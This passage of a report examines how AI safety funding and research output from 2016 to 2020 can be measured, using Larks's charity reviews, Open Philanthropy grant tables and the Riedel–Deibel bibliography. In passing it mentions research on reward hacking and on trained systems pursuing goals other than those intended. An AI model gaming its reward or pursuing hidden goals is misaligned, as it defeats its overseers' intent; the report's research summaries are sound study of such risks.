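| MIRI | 9.35 | 7.50 | 13.38 | 11.53 |
| CHAI | 4.65 | 1.65 | 3.89 | 0.89 |
| Ought | 1.80 | 1.20 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| GCRI | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AI Impacts | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The last column is approximate. The organisations answered Larks at different times in the autumn, and a large gift could arrive between one answer and the next. In 2018 GCRI received $250,000, almost twice its spending for the year, after some of the other organisations had already sent their figures. The organisations may also have defined pledges differently.

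The gaps between money raised and money spent are large. In 2020, MIRI raised about $4m more than it spent, while CHAI raised only about half of what it spent and covered the rest with earlier grants. If CHAI researchers published more that year, the money raised that year would do little to explain it. A study comparing yearly donations with yearly papers would therefore tend to underestimate the connection between them.

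Reserves also show when money had stopped being the main limit on an organisation. MIRI was short of money in 2016, but by the end of 2021 large gifts of cryptocurrency had raised its reserves to about $30m, enough for roughly five years. It still planned to cut its spending to about $6m in 2022. Disappointing results had led it to wind down the research programme it began in 2017, and most of its engineers had left.

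### Organisations without figures

FHI's missing budget is the most serious gap in the charity figures. FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review, and it did not answer questions about donations in 2018 or 2019. In 2020 it replied only after publication, saying that it could not share its finances but would still welcome donations. By 2021 the university had barred it from raising funds, and it again gave no figures. In 2018 Larks suspected that FHI was the only organisation in the review that might have a larger budget than MIRI. FHI had just received a grant of $13.4m over three years, or about $4.5m a year if spent evenly.

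Other budgets are missing for more ordinary reasons. CHAI was not looking for donations in 2017, so Larks discussed its papers only briefly and gave no budget. BERI asked Larks to remove its section from the 2018 review. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that opened in 2019 with $55m from Open Philanthropy, did not seem to need money from small donors. Larks also gave no budget for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

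The reviews have gaps because Larks wanted to help individuals decide where to give, and had little reason to press for accounts from an organisation that did not need their money. Rich organisations were therefore more likely to be missing than poor ones, although MIRI is a large exception. Coverage also improved. The 2016 review gives that year's spending for three organisations, and the 2020 review gives spending for at least nine, so part of any rise in the combined total would come from Larks having asked more people.

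The budget figures leave out company teams. Larks reviewed papers from OpenAI and DeepMind every year from 2018 and praised many of them, but gave no safety budget for either company because small donors could not usefully support them. If companies still paid for most of the safety work on deep reinforcement learning, as in Farquhar's figures for 2016, the reviews have the least information about money where much of the neural-network safety research was being done. The main exception is CHAI, which did a good deal of machine-learning research, but its budget figures begin only in 2018.

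## Research in the yearly charity reviews

Larks's reviews cover the field's research more fully than its money. Larks described individual papers in about a paragraph each and usually gave an opinion, so the reviews from 2016 to 2020 show what one careful donor thought important while the field was taking up neural networks. They are a poor basis for simple counts of papers, because the way Larks chose papers changed over time and favoured some kinds of research over others.

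### How Larks chose and credited papers

Larks concentrated on papers, partly because they were easier to assess, and gave little attention to conferences, public outreach and, at first, blog posts. Larks also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would do this better than popular campaigns.

This rule mattered most for MIRI. When Larks asked about its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to results its researchers had posted on an online forum, including a solution to a problem about how agents can form stable models of one another. Larks treated these posts as unfinished work and waited for papers. Larks wrote that, going by papers alone, 2017 looked like "something of a 'down year'" for MIRI, whereas the posts would have made it look much more productive. Larks later relaxed the rule, and all three MIRI items in the 2020 review are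 forum posts.

Each review covers roughly December to November, because Larks published too early to include December's papers and tried to include them in the next review. Some papers still ended up in the wrong year. The 2017 review includes a MIRI paper by Kosoy that Larks dated to December 2016, though a first version had been online since August. The 2018 review includes DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which came out in November 2017.

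Larks judged organisations, not individual researchers, and so had to decide which organisation to credit for each paper. Larks assumed that the first author had usually done most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and an existential risk institute, Larks credited the institute. Larks settled the remaining cases by judgement. For example, Stuart Armstrong had ties to both FHI and MIRI, and Larks assigned him to FHI.

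Larks also asked whether researchers who were not worried about AI risk would have produced a paper anyway. MIRI's mathematical research did very well on this test, since almost nobody else would have done it. Research on neural networks tends to do worse, because companies have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions. Riedel and Deibel used a similar test to decide which papers to leave out of their bibliography, but Larks mainly used it to judge how valuable a paper was.

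Coverage varied from year to year. Because FHI had opted out of the 2017 review, Larks mentioned only two of its papers on catastrophic risk that year, despite what Larks called "an impressive list of publications". In 2018, Larks reviewed CHAI in detail for the first time and first gave OpenAI and DeepMind full sections. A count of machine-learning papers in the reviews would therefore jump in 2018 even if the field had published no more of them than before. Coverage of CHAI was never complete. In 2020, Larks described the CHAI entries as just a sample and pointed out that a small organisation with a single report would have had all of its output reviewed.

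Papers funded by FLI's grants are probably under-represented too. In 2016 Larks planned to judge FLI by the research it had paid for, and read at least 26 of the papers, but ran out of time and decided that FLI's main contribution was building agreement among AI researchers. A university group with an FLI grant was therefore likely to appear only if Larks found its paper interesting.

Larks left out a good deal of work for being poor, usually without naming it. In the 2018 review, Larks complained that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" and that peer review was bad at stopping them. A paper may be missing from the reviews because Larks disliked it, thought it irrelevant or never saw it.

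Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Larks for reading the papers and forming an opinion instead of counting them. Flint wanted donors to fund "depth", meaning technical work that improves understanding of how to build beneficial AI, but thought such work was very hard to recognise. Even in hindsight, Flint found it difficult to say which work from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field. Larks's favourites are therefore better evidence of what seemed promising at the time than of what turned out to matter.

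The two also disagreed about growth. Larks thought that interesting problems draw people into a field and that solving them draws in more, in a repeating cycle, which would make a rising number of papers partly good in itself. Flint replied that growth usually makes deep work harder, much as adding code to a program makes the program harder to keep reliable. On this view, a rising number of papers could be a warning. A commenter thought the danger was smaller because researchers can ignore most of what others publish.

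Larks thanked Flint and Jess Riedel, who later co-authored the bibliography, for comments on drafts of the first two reviews. If the reviews and the bibliography agree about which papers belong to the field, this is partly because the same small group discussed the question.

### The papers Larks singled out

In 2016 Larks named the five most valuable papers of the year, and four of them were theoretical. MIRI's *Logical Induction* derives probabilities for unproved mathematical statements from an imaginary market in shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The main requirement is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. *Logical Induction* proves that prices can meet this requirement, and that prices that meet it have many of the properties one would want in a reasoner's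 beliefs.

Another MIRI paper showed how programs with limited resources can cooperate by proving facts about each other's behaviour. Jan Leike, working with MIRI researchers, described a class of idealised agents that each assign some probability to how the others actually behave. Larks also chose the work by FHI and DeepMind on interrupting a learning system.

The remaining choice was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Larks called arguably the best paper of the year. Its list of problems includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. None of the five papers was mainly an experiment on neural networks, but Larks already doubted that MIRI's plan would suit every route to advanced AI, and mentioned that the answer might be "just to add enough layers to your neural net".

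A year later, Larks's favourite was probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In their experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions were used as the reward to train a second network to control the robot or play the game. The method worked significantly better than Larks had expected.

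In 2017 FHI also took part in a neural-network experiment in which a program learned from a human overseer to recognise and block catastrophic moves in Atari games. The authors concluded that their approach would not scale to harder settings, and Larks praised them for publishing a negative result. MIRI's papers that year included several new explanations of older ideas, and Larks found nothing as impressive as *Logical Induction*.

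In 2018 Larks described seven papers as excellent. Three of them trained neural networks, and all three came from OpenAI or DeepMind:

- *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (OpenAI) tested a way to train a system on questions too hard for a person to answer directly. An overseer breaks a question into easier parts, the system answers the parts, and the system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. The experiments used algorithms in place of human overseers.
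- *AI Safety via Debate* (OpenAI) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. The authors tested a simple version in which the debaters revealed a few parts of an image to a judge who could not see the rest.
- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (DeepMind) offered small simulated worlds for testing whether a learning system behaves safely. Larks hoped that such tests would become routine, but found only one paper from the following year that cited the work and used them.

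The other four were two theoretical papers from FHI, a philosophy paper on risk aversion and a large survey of moral opinions about driverless cars. In one of the FHI papers, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want if they may be irrational in unknown ways. For example, someone who loses at chess might want to win but play badly, or want to lose and play well.

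CHAI researchers responded to this result in one of the nine pieces that Larks called excellent in 2019. They built a system that learned people's preferences and biases together, and it did fairly well in small simulated worlds as long as it assumed that people were close to rational. Their experiment grew out of a theoretical problem, which suggests that theoretical and experimental research were not simply competing for the field's attention.

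Only two more of the nine pieces tested learning methods. The rest included two economic models, a magazine article and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by researchers from MIRI and elsewhere. It argues that training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. The paper is about systems produced by machine learning but reports no experiments.

Among Larks's favourite papers, experiments became prominent in 2017 and 2018, mainly at two companies, while theory continued elsewhere. The favourites therefore do not show a steady move from theory to neural networks, though a handful of papers chosen by one person could easily miss a broader change.

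### The figure of about 95 papers

One sign of such a change is in the 2017 review, where Larks was pleased to see about 95 papers "addressing" the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* roughly 18 months after it came out. Larks discussed far fewer technical papers that year.

Larks did not explain how the figure was reached. It may be the number of papers that had cited *Concrete Problems*, including those that mentioned the list only in passing. The review's bibliography contains several papers with little obvious connection to catastrophic risk, including one on dividing up microscope images and another on how storage errors affect neural networks. Larks may have found them while looking through the papers that cited *Concrete Problems*.

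A paper on one of the problems listed in *Concrete Problems* may still owe little to that list. Larks gave the example of DropoutDAgger, a method in which a system learns by copying an expert and may explore only while its choices stay close to the expert's. The method fits the listed problem of safe exploration, but Larks noticed that it largely extended earlier research on self-driving cars, which had appeared in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems*. The authors might well have written the paper without the list.

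Larks gave many papers of this kind little credit for another reason. A method that prevents accidents in today's systems also makes those systems more useful, and Larks thought such work probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer unless it also addressed the larger problems. Larks declined to name the papers.

Therefore, 95 is much too high a count of neural-network safety papers as the field's record-keepers narrowly define them. It is better evidence that mainstream researchers were working on related problems by 2017. Many of them probably had ordinary university or company funding, so this wider literature could have grown without money from donors worried about catastrophe.

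### MIRI's turn to machine learning and its unpublished research

Larks thought MIRI's 2016 decision to spend more time on machine learning was possibly a mistake, because mainstream researchers could do that work more easily than they could do MIRI's mathematics, and because it seemed to lie outside MIRI's expertise. A reviewer who believed experiments were the best way forward would probably have welcomed the decision, and might have chosen different papers in later years.

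By the end of 2017, Larks saw less change than MIRI had announced. Most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations, so either the plan had changed or the machine-learning work had not yet led to papers.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, so outsiders could no longer judge its research output. MIRI was concerned that research meant to make AI safer might also help someone build a dangerous system. Larks had understood that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its public work, but had not expected nearly all of its research to become private.

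Larks found the policy reasonable but awkward for donors. Researchers might avoid important problems if they had to publish everything to raise money. But a group with nothing to show could claim to have valuable secrets. Large donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but Larks did not know whether any had. Larks also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it.

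| Review | MIRI work that Larks discussed as its own research |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 papers |
| 2018 | 4 blog posts or series of posts |
| 2019 | 2 papers |
| 2020 | 3 forum posts |

The table leaves out 2017, when Larks mentioned a mixture of papers, posts and a book. MIRI published less as its budget grew, so dividing papers by spending would suggest that its research had become far less productive. Its unpublished results may not have made up much of the difference, since MIRI later wound down its main programme for lack of progress.

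MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results also distorts the balance between theory and experiments in the public record. MIRI was the largest group working on agent foundations, so theory's share of published work would have fallen even if nobody had started new experiments. This may explain some of the apparent turn towards neural networks after 2018.

### Subject tags in 2020

From 2019 Larks tagged each paper by subject so that readers could search for a topic, but did not publish totals. The count below covers the 88 items that the 2020 review discusses under 13 research organisations, from FHI to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It leaves out the rest of the review, from a training programme called AI Safety Camp onwards. The middle column lists Larks's tags, but the count and the grouping were made for this report.

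| Subject | Tags and number of items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, strategy and policy | Forecasting 15, Strategy 12, Politics 10 | 37 |
| Learning systems and human oversight | Amplification 5, ValueLearning 4, RL 3, IRL 3, Capabilities 2, Corrigibility 1, GPT-3 1, Transparency 1 | 20 |
| Near-term AI | NearAI 9 | 9 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | AgentFoundations 6, DecisionTheory 2 | 8 |
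| Overviews and textbooks | Overview 5, Textbook 1 | 6 |
| Ethics | Ethics 4 | 4 |
| Other | OtherXrisk 2, Misc 2 | 4 |

RL stands for reinforcement learning and IRL for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

Forecasting, strategy and policy make up 37 of the items (42%), 13 of them from FHI, although Larks had written in 2019 that many strategy papers added little. Larks had also admitted to finding essays easier to understand and judge than technical papers, despite thinking the technical papers much more valuable. This and the incomplete coverage of CHAI probably make technical research look scarcer than it was.

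Eight of the ten items from OpenAI and DeepMind fall under learning systems and human oversight, compared with 12 of the 78 from the other organisations. In one of the eight, OpenAI researchers applied the approach of the 2017 preferences experiment to language. They trained a model to summarise posts and news articles by learning which summaries people preferred, and readers on average rated its summaries above those written by humans.

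The tags cannot be used to count neural-network safety papers, because Larks used "ValueLearning" both for the OpenAI experiment and for an FHI-led paper that proved results about agents that learn their goals while acting. Two of OpenAI's other items, on GPT-3 and on how performance improves as models grow, are about neural networks but mainly concern what the models can do. The tags also cannot be used for a comparison with 2019, when Larks used a different list that included "ML_safety" but had no tag for value learning.

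## Grant databases and the dating of money

Grant databases show when a funder promised money to an organisation, while Larks's reviews show what some organisations spent in a year. The main grant records for 2015 to 2020 are Open Philanthropy's list of its own grants, the published decisions of two smaller funds, and the Donations List Website, which gathers grants from many donors.

### What a grant record contains

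Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the foundation's list of AI grants as it stood in 2025, has columns for each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The title usually gives the purpose, but many titles mention only "General Support", which lets the recipient decide how to use the money. No column gives the length of the grant or the dates of the payments, so adding up the amounts by year puts all of a five-year grant in its first year.

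Some grants benefit a group other than the recipient. Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $400,000 in July 2017, $250,000 in January 2019 and $705,000 in November 2019, at least partly so that BERI could provide staff for CHAI. According to Timelines Wiki, the January 2019 grant was for hiring machine-learning research engineers. A search for grants to CHAI would miss that grant, although few others were so clearly for the skills needed for neural-network experiments.

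Grant databases also leave out work that companies pay for themselves, such as DeepMind's safety research. OpenAI received a grant because it began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, and investments do not appear in grant databases either.

### Looking up the grants today

Open Philanthropy's records have become harder to search since the foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving, which it announced on 18 November 2025. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), each fund now has a page with its own featured grants, and the funds no longer share a central database. These pages may well leave out some grants.

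The old database also labelled grants inconsistently. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found 107 grants on the website with AI risk as their focus area but only three with that label in the downloadable file, and he trusted the website. The website's labels could also mislead. In 2025 it listed one grant to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research under AI risk and another, for $885,000, under global catastrophic risks.

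Vipul Naik created the Donations List Website and maintains it with help from Issa Rice. Rice explains in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* that the site has a page for each donor, each recipient and each pairing of the two, and that most pages let users filter donations by cause. One page, for example, shows every recorded grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI. Rice also used the site to look for money that might have reached MIRI indirectly, through organisations that Open Philanthropy funded or people who worked for them.

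Rice warned that the site's cause labels were somewhat ad hoc and that the same cause sometimes had several names. Searching by donor is therefore safer. The site also was not updated on a regular schedule, so a grant could be missing because nobody had entered it yet.

The two smaller funds are the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from individuals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Both make grants in rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund announces the results of each round, often with written reasons, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its recommendations on its website.

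### Open Philanthropy's grants by year

Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation was very unsure which interventions would help. It therefore funded academic research, new institutions and ways for people to enter the field, and was happy to support grantees who disagreed with each other.

Open Philanthropy's first AI grant in this period was its contribution to FLI's 2015 competition. In August 2016 it gave $5.6m to open CHAI and $500,000 to MIRI. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30m for general support. In January 2019 it founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, with $55m over five years.

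In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75m over three years and gave two main reasons. A machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed *Logical Induction* very positively, and the foundation had by then made enough other grants in the field that one to MIRI was less likely to look like an outsized endorsement. The grant's date therefore depended partly on the foundation's other grants, and the research that helped MIRI win it was a year old.

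The table below totals the grants in Timelines Wiki, in millions of dollars. It spreads the larger multi-year grants evenly from the month of the award and counts all others in full in the year of the award.

| $ million | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | After 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI: $5.6m over five years | – | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI: $30m over three years | – | – | 8.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 | – |
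| MIRI: three grants, 2017 to 2020 | – | – | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| CSET: $55m over five years | – | – | – | – | 11.0 | 11.0 | 33.0 |
| Doctoral fellowships, 2019 and 2020 | – | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| All other grants | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | – |
| Total, spread over terms | 1.2 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 26.6 | 21.7 | 41.5 |
| Total by award date | 1.2 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 1.1 | 61.4 | 11.6 | – |

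If each grant is counted in the year it was awarded, funding fell by 97% in 2018 and then rose in 2019 to 58 times its 2018 level. If each grant is spread over its term, funding fell by 18% and then doubled. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

Three of the terms are assumptions. Timelines Wiki gives no term for the OpenAI grant, and the table uses three years. The 2020 fellowships lasted five years, so the table uses the same term for those of 2019. Timelines Wiki gives two years for CHAI's founding grant, but the table uses five, which seems more likely because Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant until January 2021 and CHAI still had $4.65m in cash and pledges at the end of 2019. Using two years would change no year's total by more than $1.7m.

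The 2018 total is certainly too low. Timelines Wiki lists no amount for the seven doctoral fellowships Open Philanthropy funded that year. It also omits Open Philanthropy's three-year grant of $13.4m to FHI, though FHI worked on other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

Grilo's figures can be used to estimate how much else is missing. He fitted a straight line to the foundation's yearly AI totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, and used it to forecast $105m for 2025. Without his allowance for later inflation, the forecast is about $96m. The same line gives about $31m for 2018, the middle year. A line fitted this way passes through the average of the data, so the seven years must have totalled about $216m. The grants with amounts in Timelines Wiki come to about $157m on the same basis. Timelines Wiki carries a warning that it may leave out small grants, but a gap of nearly $60m probably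 includes some large ones. Some of the missing money may belong to 2021, for which Timelines Wiki lists several grants without amounts.

Grilo's trend line rises by $9.3m a year, which he described as growth with 90% confidence. That description overstates the result, which has a p-value of 0.11. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. Grilo had only seven yearly totals, and single awards dominated some of them.

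The sizes of individual grants help explain the jumps. After a reader questioned his method, Grilo tested whether the amounts followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) and found that they clearly did not. They were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve. Most amounts in such a distribution are fairly small and a few are enormous, so a year's total depends heavily on whether it includes one of the enormous grants.

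### Four grants in 2019 and 21 in 2020

Larks's reviews illustrate this problem. Larks counted 11 AI risk grants from Open Philanthropy in 2018, four in 2019 and 21 in 2020. One of the 2019 grants was $55m to CSET. For 2020, Larks estimated that the foundation had spent about $19m on AI, including some relevant grants listed under other headings. By award date, funding fell by at least 65% from 2019 to 2020, while the number of grants rose fivefold.

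Neither change is a good measure of how much research the foundation was supporting, because CSET did not spend its whole $55m grant in 2019. Spread evenly over five years, the grant provides $11m in each of 2019 and 2020. If every other grant stays in the year of its award, the 2019 total falls from $61.4m to $17.4m, the 2020 total rises from Larks's $19m to $30m, and funding grows by 72% between the two years.

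Spreading the other long grants as well removes most of this growth. OpenAI's grant contributes $10m to 2019 but only $1.7m to 2020, and more than half of MIRI's 2020 grant moves into later years. The totals become $26.6m for 2019 and $21.7m for 2020, but the 2020 total excludes about $7.4m that is part of Larks's $19m but not listed in Timelines Wiki. If the recipients spent all of that in 2020, the 2020 total would be $29.1m. The change from 2019 to 2020 is therefore between a fall of 19% and a rise of 9%.

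The count of four grants is uncertain too. Timelines Wiki lists six for 2019, including two from November, $1m for Ought and $705,000 for BERI. The foundation may not have added those two to its database by the time Larks published in December. Larks gave the same count a year later, perhaps without checking it again. The count also depends on how the foundation groups its awards. For example, Timelines Wiki has one entry for the eight doctoral fellowships of 2019.

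Slightly different award dates could have changed these comparisons greatly. If Open Philanthropy had approved CSET's grant a month earlier, the award-date totals would have been $56.1m for 2018 and $6.4m for 2019. In January 2021 the funder renewed CHAI's funding with $11.4m over five years and gave CSET another $8m. If it had made both awards in December 2020, the 2020 total in Timelines Wiki would have been $30.9m instead of $11.6m.

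Spreading a grant evenly over its term is only a guess about spending. CSET had to hire its staff, which suggests that it spent less than $11m in its first year. But when Open Philanthropy added the $8m, CSET would still have had $33m of the original grant on an even schedule. CSET may have spent the money faster, or Open Philanthropy may have wanted it to take on more work.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI overlapped. MIRI received a two-year grant of $2.1m in February 2019, when its 2017 grant still had 20 months to run, and another two-year grant of $7.7m in February 2020, before the earlier two had ended. Together, the three grants provided $5.5m for 2020, equal to 74% of what MIRI spent that year. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it planned to fund roughly half of MIRI's budget. MIRI probably saved some of the money, since its reserves grew by about $4m in 2020.

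A single entry can also combine money from several donors. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46m of the $7.7m in one Open Philanthropy entry, so adding his donations to Open Philanthropy's would count that $1.46m twice.

### Which grants paid for safety research

CSET and OpenAI received $85m between them, or 70% of the money that Timelines Wiki lists for 2015 to 2020. Whether their grants count as AI safety funding therefore affects the total more than any other classification decision.

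CSET worked mainly on near-term policy, such as how new technologies affect national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services. In March 2018, before CSET opened, he argued that people should worry more about badly engineered systems that attackers could exploit and less about a superintelligent AI getting out of control. Most of CSET's work would therefore fall outside the narrow sense of AI safety that Riedel and Deibel used.

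CSET could still be included, since Larks found its grant among Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants, and Berger and Oehlsen write that one of the foundation's early aims was to set up institutions to study possible policy responses. The grant belongs in a total of what Open Philanthropy spent because of its concern about AI, but not in a total for comparison with neural-network safety papers, because even the relevant part of CSET's work was policy research.

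OpenAI is a harder case because it published neural-network safety papers, but the grant was for general support and OpenAI mostly did other research. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $0.45m on safety in 2016, about 4% of its total spending of $11m. At that rate, only $1.2m of the $30m would have gone to safety. The proportion was probably higher by 2018, when two of the seven papers Larks called excellent came from OpenAI.

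Open Philanthropy also gained a seat on OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky took, so it was paying partly for influence over a company that might one day build very capable AI. If that influence made OpenAI more careful, the grant could have improved safety even if it funded no extra papers. Either way, counting the $30m as spending on safety research would be misleading.

The next table gives the totals with and without each grant. All columns except the last spread the grants over their terms.

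| $ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2015–2020, spread | 2015–2020, by award date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed grants | 16.4 | 13.4 | 26.6 | 21.7 | 80.7 | 122.2 |
| Without CSET | 16.4 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| Without OpenAI | 8.0 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 50.7 | 92.2 |
| Without either | 8.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 28.7 | 37.2 |

The six-year total ranges from $28.7m to $122.2m, depending only on how one dates and classifies the same list of grants. In 2020, funding falls by nearly a third if one excludes CSET, but rises by a fifth if one excludes OpenAI.

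The lowest row is the best guide to Open Philanthropy's support for dedicated safety groups, although it leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on safety. Its 2017 figure is probably too high. It includes the full amounts of grants to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms ($2.4m), FHI ($2.0m) and a law programme at the University of California, Los Angeles ($1.5m), because Timelines Wiki doesn't list their durations. If those grants lasted several years, some of the money belongs in 2018 and later, and the apparent fall in 2018 would be smaller.

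Excluding CSET and OpenAI, MIRI received the most, with $14.1m of the $37.2m counted by award date. CHAI received $5.6m directly, and at most another $1.4m through BERI. These figures only partly fit Ngo's argument that Open Philanthropy favoured prestigious institutions over MIRI. The August 2016 grants fit it well, since CHAI received 11 times as much as MIRI. By the end of 2020 MIRI had received about twice as much as CHAI, but the renewal a month later put CHAI ahead again.

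### The two smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in February 2017. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Larks complained that he made grants infrequently and mostly to well-known organisations. His last set of grants, in August 2018, included $488,994 for MIRI. Some of that money could have been in the fund for 18 months, but the grant date doesn't show this delay.

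A new team then began making many small grants, often to individuals. The fund announced 49 grants worth $1.80m in 2019 and 33 worth $1.39m in 2020, an average of about $39,000 each. It also supported work on other subjects, and Timelines Wiki estimates that AI safety received about half of the money in the first two rounds of 2019 and about a quarter in the third, which comes to roughly $0.8m for the year. An individual with a small grant can start work without recruiting anyone, so the research probably began sooner after these awards than it would after a large grant to a new centre.

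The fund did not always pay what its managers recommended. In 2019 they recommended $300,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, but the fund paid only half because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then had to approve the fund's grants, did not approve the rest. A private donor paid the other half. In 2020 the fund withheld one recipient's name. The date of a round can also be ambiguous. Timelines Wiki dates a $466,000 round to November 2019, but Larks could not see the details that December and included it in part of the next year's analysis.

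The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2m from BERI. It also supported causes other than AI, and the largest grant in its second round was $300,000 to a longevity institute. In the first half of 2020 it gave away about $1.8m, and Larks thought $1.2m of that was related to AI.

Tallinn's donations show how easily the same money could be counted in more than one year. He gave BERI about $5m in December 2017. BERI gave MIRI $600,000 in early 2019, and later that year it passed some of Tallinn's money to the new fund, which then made its own grants. Adding up all these transfers would count some dollars three times, under dates up to two years apart. Counting only payments to the organisations that did the work avoids this.

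Even grant recipients could misjudge how much money they would receive. At the end of 2019, MIRI included an expected $600,000 from BERI in its estimate of its reserves, but BERI gave it $300,000 the following March.

In February 2020 Tallinn committed to giving, each year until 2024, at least $2m or 20,000 times the year's lowest price for one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, whichever was more. At a lowest price of $500, he would owe $10m. Nobody could have entered that commitment in a grant database as a single sum, because the amount depended on future prices.

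## A bibliography of safety papers from 2016 to 2020

Larks discussed the papers that seemed useful to donors and did not try to list every safety paper. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI), by Riedel and Deibel (2020), comes much closer to a full list. It has about 930 items. About 360 are formal papers that 17 safety organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, produced from 2016 to 2020. Formal papers include journal articles, conference papers, books, preprints and institutes' own reports. Riedel and Deibel tried to find every formal paper from these organisations in this period. The other 570 or so are older works, web posts and papers from elsewhere, and the coverage of these is patchy.

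The database was a side project, meant to help donors compare organisations and give later researchers something to build on. Riedel volunteered and paid Deibel $20 an hour from personal funds, according to *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for language models. The two asked the organisations for lists of their papers, and almost all replied. They also emailed some authors, searched Google Scholar and went through existing reviews, including those by Larks, who in turn used the database. Riedel was sure they had still missed many papers.

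### The test for inclusion

Riedel and Deibel included only papers that had substantial content on how to get good outcomes from transformative AI and were directly motivated by that problem. They therefore left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that motivation.

Most research on adversarial examples fails this test, because companies that sell image-recognition software have their own obvious reason to do it. The results might still help make transformative AI safe, but Riedel and Deibel thought there were far too many papers "merely relevant to safety" to list.

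Some researchers avoid mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances, so the compilers could not rely on a search for the term and had to judge each paper separately. They generally left out papers on the safety of driverless cars and kept papers on the foundations of decision theory. They also left out popular articles and papers that only tried to recruit researchers. They set a very low standard of quality for formal papers, but included blog posts only if they were well known in the field.

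The choice of test greatly affects the measured size of the field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much broader definition and counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023.

The test is also hard to apply. Alex and colleagues gave crowd workers the written criteria and 50 examples that Riedel and Deibel had already labelled, then asked them to label 100 more, with five workers voting on each. The researchers measured agreement with Riedel and Deibel using F1, a score that falls when labellers apply a label wrongly or miss items it should cover. They averaged the F1 scores for the two labels, "safety research" and "not safety research". Perfect agreement would score 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5, because the two labels were almost equally common. The crowd workers scored 0.61, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 0.66.

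The workers' low score suggests that the written criteria leave many cases unclear to anyone who does not know the field well. It does not mean that the database is wrong, since the workers were not experts. Riedel, who called himself a layman on technical questions, expected that the database contained mistakes.

Some of the labelled examples, which are available online as *tai safety research*, look doubtful. Riedel and Deibel accepted a 2005 paper on whether physical disasters, such as a microscopic black hole, could destroy the Earth, but rejected "Thread: Circuits", a 2020 project in which OpenAI researchers tried to reverse-engineer a neural network. Other record-keepers would probably count that project as safety research, and a count of neural-network safety papers needs to include work of that kind.

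### The argument over robustness papers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the comments on Riedel and Deibel's post that the test favoured certain organisations. The database included AugMix, a method that helps image classifiers cope with distorted pictures, but left out a paper on a benchmark for the same problem. Both papers were published in the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author, but the missing one had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

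Steinhardt made a similar point about verification, which here means proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had written an early and influential paper on it. The database left that paper out but included DeepMind papers on almost identical topics, some of which built on it. Steinhardt argued that if Wong and Kolter's paper failed the test, about half of DeepMind's papers should fail too.

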